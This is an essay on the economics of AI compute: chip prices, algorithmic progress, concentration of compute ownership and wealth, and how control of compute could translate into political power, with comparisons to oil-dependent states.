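Making a chip more productive can raise or lower its value, depending on how far the price of its output falls. Suppose a chip writes 10 reports an hour, which sell for 30 cents each, and a new algorithm raises that to 20 reports. If customers want many more reports and the price falls only to 20 cents, the chip's hourly earnings rise from $3 to $4. If customers already have nearly all the reports they want and the price falls to 10 cents, its earnings drop to $2. The rising price of the four-year-old H100 suggests that customers in 2026 still wanted much more AI work than they had.

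### Better models from less compute

The same question arises in training, where algorithms reduce the compute it takes to make a model in the first place. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms accounted for about 0.30 units of that. With k at 0.168, this means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

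Under the formula, growth in training compute, which Epoch AI puts at four- to fivefold a year, accounts for the other 0.25 units. So algorithms contributed a little over half of the improvement. The estimate is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues had to get k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the annual reduction could be anything from none to fiftyfold depending on the family.

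Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company could do 10^26 operations in a little over three months on 30,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed. Those chips would be about 0.2% of the compute that was running worldwide at the end of 2025.

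Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, lists experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as the other uses. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, can improve the model a great deal without a better starting point. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

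Finding better algorithms takes compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same staff and ten times the compute, a laboratory would progress about 2.8 times as fast. If AI did the research, the labor would also run on compute. Ten times the compute could then supply ten times the labor and ten times the experiments, making progress ten times as fast. In this model, algorithmic progress depends more on compute as AI takes over the research, which favors those who own the most compute.

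Large owners also gain more from some discoveries. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A small laboratory that read about the technique would gain little from it.

Small owners do better when they are copying a capability that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the AI safety organization MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to do this fell between 16- and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, matching a model that took 30,000 chips three months to train would take between 500 and 1,900 chips for three months a year later.

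In response to Kaplan's figures, the forum user backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that international agreements could no longer rely on monitoring large clusters if frontier models needed so little compute. Another user replied, fairly, that the figures describe only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more.

Compute owners would keep some of their advantage even if training took much less compute. A follower with 500 chips might be able to train a model as good as last year's best but, as with an open model, would still need far more compute to run it on a large scale.

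### Model makers against chip owners

Models are scarce only because their developers keep the weights secret, with some legal protection. That secrecy is worth less when free, open-weight models are better.

Suppose a chip does $5 of work an hour running the best free model and $6 running the leading closed model. No customer will pay the closed model's developer more than $1 an hour. If chips are scarce, their owners can charge up to $5, since customers can get that much work from the free model. If chips are plentiful and cost $1.80 an hour, the developer still gets $1 and the customer keeps the remaining $3.20. Good free models therefore limit what developers can earn, but the rest of the value goes to chip owners only while chips are scarce.

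Now suppose the free models fall years behind and do only $2 of work an hour, and the leading developer has no close rival. Chip owners have no better customer, so the developer can rent their chips for a little over $2 and keep almost $4. A company with that lead could take most of the income without owning any chips.

Two closed developers with equally good models would help chip owners as much as a free model does, because they would bid against each other for chips. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of the rise in chip rental prices. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. That may be well above the usual price.

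A lasting lead is therefore worth a lot of money. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another. That gap equals four to five months of progress at the pace they measured, and by their formula a developer could close it with about 3.3 times the training compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality".

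A lead of a few months may matter less and less for routine work. Once a free model can keep a company's books without mistakes, the company has no reason to pay for a better one. But in a lawsuit or a race to a patent, having the better model may decide who wins, so customers would keep paying for a small lead.

Leads could also grow. A laboratory that uses its best model for research may improve that model faster than its rivals improve theirs, and it need not release the model to do so. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November 2026, against 179.4 for its best released model. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, successive Anthropic releases from earlier that year. OpenAI also had an unreleased model stronger than its released ones, so this doesn't show that either company was increasing a lead over the other.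 But comparisons between released models can miss a growing lead.

### Telling the cases apart

A shortage of either factories or electricity would cause high rental prices, so we could not tell from high prices alone which input was scarce. The table lists the combinations to look for.

| What is scarce | Rental price of chips | Unusually high profits | Waits for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, even for old ones | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Short, with powered sites standing empty |
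| Electricity and sites | High for connected chips, while unconnected ones sell cheaply | Power companies and owners of connected sites | Long |
| The best models | Close to cost, or what the next-best model can earn | The leading developer | Could be either |
| Land or minerals | Close to cost | Landowners and mining companies | Short, unless the power plants lack materials |

Judging by profit margins, the scarcity has been in the chip supply chain, particularly in chip design. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had about 75 cents of every dollar of sales left after production costs, compared with about 56 cents for TSMC and 51 cents for ASML in 2024. These margins overstate the rent because they also have to cover research. By 2026 the big cloud companies were spending most of their operating profits on new data centers, which suggests they expected compute to stay profitable, though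 they could be wrong.

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of the split between models and compute. In May 2026 its revenue was approaching $45 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, and it was reportedly spending about $6 billion a quarter on compute. That was more than half of its revenue, although some of the spending was an investment in future models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that quarterly spending had risen to nearly $10 billion by the third quarter.

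The rise in the price of old H100s is some evidence that chips were scarcer than electricity in September 2026. Newer chips do more work with the same power. If power had been the main constraint and new chips had been easy to buy, data center owners would have replaced their H100s, and the rental price should have fallen. Instead, as 정 reported, companies were apparently turning to H100s because they couldn't get enough newer chips. Such a shortage can end when factories make enough chips, and resale prices would then help show whether electricity had become the main constraint.

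## How concentrated ownership is and whether it would grow

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google owned the most AI compute, mainly because it designs its own chips, known as TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of them from TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI, which leaves roughly 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the biggest American owners.

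### Counting other companies' chips

None of these companies publishes a full count, so Epoch AI estimates the counts from sales. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, says that about half of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, such as Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. It then compares the results with what each company spent on buildings and equipment. For example, keeping Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's sales at 11% in 2025 would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate to about 13%.

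The error ranges are fairly wide. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so Google's share of the world total could be about 22% to 27%. But two companies' ranges can overlap without casting doubt on which company has more, because if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, all its customers probably have more.

Some chips are missing from the count. Smugglers may have taken more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but that is only about half a percent of the world total. Epoch AI's data cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but not the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Including those would make the hyperscalers' share somewhat larger. Epoch AI also uses "own" loosely, and may credit a whole data center to a technology company when outside investors own part of it.

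An earlier summary by Epoch AI estimated the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two thirds, up from about 60%. The two versions' estimates of the share differ by a few percentage points, but both show it rising by seven or eight points in less than two years.

That increase may not continue. In the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew more slowly than its sales to other customers. Anthropic also plans to buy a large number of TPUs, which would shift some ownership away from the hyperscalers, though only to another large AI company.

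### Using compute without owning it

Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
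| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or between 38% and about half of the compute running worldwide at the time, depending on how long chips take to install. Epoch AI says its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could also change by 10 to 25% depending on how it counts models that run on another company's cloud.

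Much of the other compute does work that few people would call AI labor. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose which ads and posts people see. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and makers of AI for images, biology and robots use some of the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic could soon use a much larger share of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, they had 15 to 20% of operating compute. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

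Two years of data are a weak basis for a five-year projection, and Epoch AI doesn't treat its projection as a forecast. Spending data from 2026 suggest that at least one of the two companies is keeping up the pace. In You's analysis, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has been growing threefold. If both companies sustain these rates, day-to-day command of AI labor could become much more concentrated even if nobody's share of the chips changed.

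### Who owns the owners

Who receives the income from Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, and who decides what they do, depends on who holds Google's shares and how many votes each share carries. At most companies, shareholders get dividends and votes in the same proportion, but some founders have kept more of the votes by giving themselves shares that carry extra ones. If a founder holds 12 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 12 carries ten votes while the others carry one, the founder gets 12% of the dividends and 58% of the votes (120 of 208).

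Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, which isn't a majority but is usually enough to win a shareholder vote. No individual has comparable control of Microsoft or Amazon.

Google and Meta own a little over a third of the world's AI compute. Three people could outvote all the other shareholders of both companies: Zuckerberg at Meta, and Page and Brin at Google if they agreed with each other. They can't take the compute for themselves, because directors have legal duties to the other shareholders. But they can choose the directors, who decide whether each company distributes its profits or builds more data centers. Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a June 2026 podcast, points out that Zuckerberg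 could have Meta pay out its profits but has it keep building instead.

The income goes to more people, though still a small part of the population. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares in American hands in 2023. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. If ownership of the hyperscalers is distributed the same way, the bottom half receives $1 of every $100 these companies pay to American households as shareholders.

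The hyperscalers' shareholders also own part of the companies that rent the chips. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes large and growing stakes that big technology companies hold in OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these stakes gives control. Siegler sees them as hedges that would pay off if the technology companies' own AI projects fell behind. Amazon's stake also gives anyone who buys Amazon shares a small indirect stake in Anthropic.

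### Why fortunes could keep growing apart

These figures come from an economy in which people still do most paid work. Trammell and Patel argue that ownership of all kinds of capital, including compute, would become far more concentrated once machines could do that work instead. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

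In the past, capital accumulation has tended to correct itself. A workshop with three workers gets little use out of a tenth hammer, so the return on hammers falls as their owner buys more, while wages rise because each worker is better equipped. Trammell and Patel also imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis earns more, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes nearly worthless and the benefit goes to the people who drink it.

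If capital and labor are gross substitutes, additional capital stays useful as it accumulates, because robots could use extra hammers even if there were no extra workers. The return on capital then no longer falls fast enough to protect labor's share of income, and people who save more than others can keep growing richer relative to them.

Income and wealth are already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Poorer families also tend to own capital that would be of little use to an automated economy. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, usually all or part of a modest house, which can't be used to run AI models or build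 robots.

If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no bad luck, income inequality would stop growing at some high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an example. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people don't all save the same fraction or earn the same return.

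Suppose one family has $10 million and another has $1 million. The richer family earns 10% a year and reinvests 80% of it, so its wealth grows by 8% a year. The other family earns 6% and reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 3%. After 50 years the first has about $469 million and the second about $4.4 million, so the richer family has gone from 10 times as much wealth as the other to about 107 times as much.

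Each difference increases the effect of the other. If the families earned the same 10% and differed only in how much they saved, the ratio after 50 years would be about 41 to 1. If they saved the same 80% and differed only in their returns, it would be about 45 to 1. Higher growth rates would shorten the time. If the two fortunes grew by 40% and 15% a year, as they might in a very fast-growing economy, the ratio would reach 107 to 1 in about 12 years.

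Wages would only slow the increase in inequality. If the second family also saved $50,000 a year from its pay, it would have about $10 million after 50 years, and the ratio would be 47 to 1. Inequality could therefore increase greatly even if Restrepo's result holds and total wages don't fall.

### Would the rich keep earning more?

One can easily choose saving rates and returns that make fortunes diverge, so a lot depends on whether people's saving rates and returns would keep differing. There is fairly strong evidence that richer people save more. This holds all the way up the income distribution, so it isn't only because poor people have to spend their money on food and housing. If nearly all income came from investments, those who kept saving more would end up with the highest incomes, and their reasons for saving wouldn't matter much.

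Some investors earn higher returns partly because they have more money to invest. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, and argued that the larger ones could hire better managers and choose from more investments. AI might remove some of this advantage by giving everyone good financial advice.

Access to private companies is harder to equalize. A young company often grows fastest before it sells shares to the public, and until then only its founders, its staff and large investors can own it directly. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders can't value as easily as factories. They also think extreme inequality would make the problem worse. If a few people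 owned almost everything, companies would have little reason to raise small sums from everyone else.

This is probably the weakest part of their argument. Even at 19%, about four fifths of corporate capital is in companies whose shares anyone can buy. Trammell acknowledged this on Patel's podcast. He guessed that small investors would find it easier over time to own a share of the whole economy, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind, added that the answer depends on whether AI turns out like electricity or social media. Electricity made its users rich, so an investor could benefit by owning a bit of every industry, whereas social media mostly enriched the platforms.

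New companies have also limited inherited wealth, because their founders often start with much less than the heirs of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, since whoever owns the systems will own the companies they found.

In the past, great fortunes have mostly shrunk because heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to get better at preventing this. Family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants while limiting how quickly they can spend it. Aligned AI would be an excellent trustee for someone who wanted a fortune to grow forever, because it would follow the founder's instructions and have no family of its own to spend the money on. So solving alignment could remove one of the things that have kept old fortunes from growing indefinitely.

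In the podcast, Imas said that most people who get rich eventually want to enjoy their money or be admired for giving it away. Trammell replied that wealth would still become concentrated if only a few people were exceptions, because those who never feel they have enough save the most and would own most of the wealth in the long run.

The same process could divide rich countries from poor ones. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by giving their workers better equipment, but this would no longer help if workers didn't matter to production. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its starting capital. By this measure, Chinese companies' 5% share of global compute seems small, and most countries have far less.

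Companies have so far been less predictable than this argument suggests. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. It did this with money from investors and chips rented from cloud companies, rather than with saved profits. This is some evidence that a company can catch up quickly without starting rich, although its investors and cloud providers were already rich.

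### Whether capital would keep piling up

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks Trammell and Patel go too quickly from a rising capital share to a capital share of 100%. He agrees that AI may make workers much easier to replace and that capital's share could rise a lot. But he argues that labor's share would disappear only if people had no comparative advantage in anything or if capital grew forever relative to the workforce.

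Capital grows forever only if investors always want to add more of it. An investor who expects a machine to lose 30% of its value in a year, and wants a 3% return for waiting, needs the machine to earn at least 33% of its price. Investors will therefore keep adding machines without limit only if

A > δ + ρ

A is the yearly return on one more unit of capital when there is already an enormous amount, δ is depreciation and ρ is the return savers require. If A is 40%, investors never stop adding capital. If A is 25%, they stop once the return on new machines falls to 33%, and workers keep some of the income. In a standard version of the model, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, capital's share would settle at 25/33, or about 76%. Albrecht calls this outcome transformative but points out that labor would still matter.

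AI affects both sides of the inequality. It raises A by making machines better substitutes for people. But rapid progress also raises depreciation, δ, because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. If depreciation were 10% instead of 30%, investors would need a return of only 13%, and in the second example they would never stop building. Albrecht argues that people who expect AI to improve very quickly should also expect high depreciation, and so can't assume that capital will grow without limit.

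This is a good objection to the claim that labor's share must go to zero, but a chip's price can fall by 30% while the chip works as well as ever. If the price falls because a better chip has come out, the owner can replace the lost value with a newer chip that does more calculations per dollar. Compute can therefore grow very quickly even if the total value of the world's chips doesn't. Albrecht accounts for part of this by noting that investors need a lower return when machines are cheaper to build.

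Trammell similarly said in the podcast that one robot might be able to build a hundred more in a year, but that their owner may not be much richer if the price of robots is falling just as fast. The owner would still have a hundred times as many robots to direct, so income and command of labor could become concentrated at different speeds.

Albrecht's reply also mostly leaves the case of the two families unanswered, because it treats inequality as the split between workers and owners of capital, a simplification Albrecht acknowledges. If investors did stop building at 33%, everyone who owned capital would earn about 3% after depreciation. A family content with 2% would keep saving, while a family that wanted 4% would spend what it had. Eventually the most patient families would own nearly all the capital, as the economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928. The other families would still have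 their wages, which would be worth much more in Albrecht's scenario than if labor's share of income had disappeared.

The day after Albrecht's post, Trammell and Patel added a note defining full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn very high wages. This definition makes their claim easier to defend, but it assumes the abundance of capital that Albrecht was asking them to establish. In another note, Trammell wrote that new kinds of goods might slow or even block the growth that comes from accumulating capital, but probably not forever.

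### What the argument takes for granted

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, calling it "basic math", but objects that some of those premises are unstated. People have to remain the main owners of capital and control what happens to it, and governments have to respect property rights however large the fortunes become. Mowshowitz thinks a world with such capable AI would be very unlikely to meet these conditions. If AI systems could own property, for instance, they would make better investment decisions than people and end up with most of the wealth.

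Aligned AI would deal with part of this, since it would invest for its owner as intended. Mowshowitz doubts that the world Trammell and Patel describe would come about even if alignment were solved, because compounding investment returns alone would not determine who owned what. If voters were still in charge as inequality became extreme, they would probably tax the largest fortunes heavily or confiscate them. If voters were no longer in charge, whoever had replaced them would decide who owned what.

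That criticism seems right to me for any forecast that runs for centuries, but it is weaker for forecasts of a few decades. The families in the example needed only 50 years, and many legal systems have protected large fortunes for that long. The economic models give little indication of when that protection would end. Neither Imas's models nor Trammell's include politics, as Imas acknowledged in the podcast.

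Mowshowitz also asks why inequality would matter if everyone were rich. A person with a thousand times today's income, good health and no fear of losing either might not mind that someone else owned a galaxy. Patel, however, has said that such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone else could spend $10 million a year. Mowshowitz is more convinced by the argument that people with enough wealth can use it to get power.

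Mowshowitz also dismisses Albrecht's reply, asking why anyone would study how easily capital substitutes for labor in a world where it has already replaced labor. This is a bit unfair, because Albrecht is writing largely about the decades before that happens. Those decades matter for ownership too, because the people who are richest when full automation arrives would have the best start afterward.

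### Chips and land as stores of power

Owners of AI chips have to keep replacing them to maintain their share of the total, whereas a family that owned a tenth of a country's land in 1700 could neglect it for 50 years and still own a tenth. Trammell and Patel cite research finding that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with the 5 to 10% that economists used to assume for capital in general.

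Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the physical life of a chip at seven to nine years, while companies assume six in their accounts and pessimists say three. Zeoli reports that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that they still worked. At one American computing center, technicians replaced fewer than 1% of the H100s a year.

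Investors care how long companies assume their chips will last because the assumption affects reported profits. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year in the accounts if it lasts four years and $5,000 if it lasts eight. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees, saying that better software keeps old hardware productive. If Burry is right, these companies have less profit available for buying more compute than their accounts suggest.

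Aging chips affect an owner's share of the world's compute much less than growth in the world's total does. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5 times a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will also fall toward 2.5 times a year.

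If the world's compute grew 2.5 times a year, an owner with a quarter of it who stopped buying would have less than 2% after three years, even if none of the owner's chips broke or slowed down. A newcomer who bought a tenth of all new chips would have 6% of the world's compute after one year and 8.4% after two. A newcomer could hardly build up a share of the world's land this way, because the existing owners would have to agree to sell.

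A lead in compute is therefore less durable than a lead in land, but only if the leader stops buying. Fast growth in total compute leaves ownership just as concentrated if all owners expand at the same rate. Google can keep its quarter by buying a quarter of the new chips each year, and it has large profits to spend on them. Nearly everyone else will be excluded by the amount of money required. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

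Owners can also make a short lead last longer. A company could use this year's compute to develop a better model, or use the income from that compute to buy land and power plants. It would then have an advantage even after its chips were obsolete.

The compute growth that makes leads fragile probably can't continue at this rate for many more years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, because spending on chips and data centers is already close to 1% of world output. If the world's compute grew by only 10% a year, an owner that held a quarter of it and stopped buying would still have about 16% after five years. Companies that are ahead when growth slows would therefore have much more time to use their lead than companies that are ahead now.

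## How control of compute becomes political power

People who receive most of an economy's income don't automatically govern it. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) measures the shift of power to AI by the share of total income that goes to AI labor and AI capital. That share would stay the same if a government took over every data center but kept paying the owners their dividends, even though the owners would no longer control the machines.

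Those who control compute could gain political power by spending the money it brings them on lobbying and media, or by using AI to replace the officials and soldiers that rulers now depend on. Ordinary people could also lose the leverage they have as workers and taxpayers, even if nobody tries to take it from them.

### Buying influence

Suppose the owner of a million chips earns the 94 cents an hour of rent from the earlier example on each chip, for 7,000 hours a year. That is about $6.6 billion a year more than the owner needs to stay in business, and 1% of it would pay for $66 million of lobbying and advertising. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any AI rebelling, gives as a precedent the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

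An oil company with $66 million could do the same, so this route has little to do with compute. Owning chips makes some of the work cheaper, such as drafting amendments, but opponents can rent AI workers too. A rich owner also needs the help of people who have something to offer, such as a legislator's vote, and can lose as long as voters choose the legislators.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI companies could exert pressure in ways tobacco companies never could. If a few of them supplied much of a country's labor, they could withdraw it, which would be like a national strike. They could also harm a particular firm by denying it software it relied on. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case.

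The strength of the threat depends on how hard it would be for the country to find another supplier. If one company provided 30% of a country's AI labor and rival companies had idle chips, customers could switch quickly. In a shortage like the one in 2026, the rivals would have little to sell them. A model developer could make the same threat without owning any chips, since it could refuse to serve the country.

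### Orders that nobody has to agree to

Even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security services. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits them. A government that badly mistreats the communities its soldiers come from risks a coup, and individual soldiers and officials can refuse particular orders.

Suppose a president wants to cancel an election illegally and needs the help of 20 officials, each of whom is 90% likely to comply. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If obedient AI does the work of 15 of them, the president has to persuade only five people, and the chance rises to 59%. Real officials watch one another, so a refusal might embolden the others or an arrest might frighten them, but the president is still better off with fewer people to persuade.

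A ruler might be able to replace most officials with AI while controlling only a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents could run 7 million AI workers. At that rate, replacing a million office staff would take about 70,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. At the cautious end of Epoch AI's interval, it would take 1.2 million, or 6%. These figures cover only tasks that AI could do in 2025, and replacing soldiers would also take drones or robots.

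Holding office matters more than owning compute. An AI that assesses taxes is useful only to someone with the authority, or the force, to collect them. A chip owner outside government could try to build an army of drones, but the state would see this happening and would already have an army of its own.

Revolt has been the last resort against a government that ignores its people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make revolt much harder, because a government could detect and stop unrest before it grew.

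### How citizens could lose leverage

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power, through elections or revolt. A government that lives on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts, which also make citizens better able to demand things. Technology companies that badly need programmers offer them stock options and do their laundry. If AI did the work, governments and companies could get the money without providing these benefits.

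Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument from history, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to fund public education and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may align governments with their citizens even more than elections do. If they are right, elections could continue after that dependence ended but would matter less. Politicians would rely on AI to write and interpret the laws, and the government would lose less by taking away a civil liberty than it does now.

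Strikes would also lose their force. When workers receive 55% of national income, a strike by a tenth of them costs the country very roughly 5.5% of its income while it lasts. If labor's share falls to 1%, the same strike costs about 0.1%. Restrepo finds that total wages wouldn't fall, but strikes would still weaken because their force depends on workers' share of output, not on their pay.

This outcome could arise without anyone wanting it. Drago and Laine argue that competition limits which institutions a state can keep, and that new technology changes those limits. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more widely spread. In an AI economy, a state that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that let the companies spend the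 money on better AI. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such pressures for a long time, but expect the incentives to prevail eventually.

Many people hope that some jobs will survive because we want humans to do them. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated children has less reason to pay for one.

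Redistribution could make people comfortable and still leave them less powerful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once a government distributes the income from AI, its citizens depend on it for their income and it no longer relies on them for revenue. This gives the government economic leverage over them.

### What oil did to governments

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income from a resource such as oil. They suggest tracking where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

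Most research finds that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become a democracy since 1960. It also cites an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagreed. They suspected that earlier studies had blamed oil for the effects of other lasting differences between countries, so they followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In many versions of the test, resources seemed to help democracy.

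In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before the 1970s, oil made no clear difference to whether a country became a democracy. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

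Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took more of that money by seizing the companies' property or forcing them to accept worse terms.

This distinction matters for AI because private companies now collect most of the income from compute, much as oil companies did from oil in 1960. The research on oil gives little reason to think that private ownership of this kind keeps authoritarian rulers in power. A government that nationalized its data centers would look more like a modern oil state. Ross describes a study of five former Soviet countries that found oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. But the comparison is imperfect because many AI companies, unlike foreign oil companies, can spend their profits on politics at home.

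The most persuasive evidence comes from countries whose oil was running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue began to fall about a year after the peak, and pro-democracy protests increased over the next six or seven years, as the theory predicts. The effect was clear only in countries that peaked after 1980.

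Some experimental evidence also supports the link between taxes and accountability. Ross cites an experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, where a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not.

### Norway, Guyana and Oman

These results are mostly about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. The biggest owners of compute are American companies, so the effect on democracies matters more here. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. The paper suggests that when the oil money arrived, Norway, Canada, Britain and the US already had institutions that let citizens monitor their governments.

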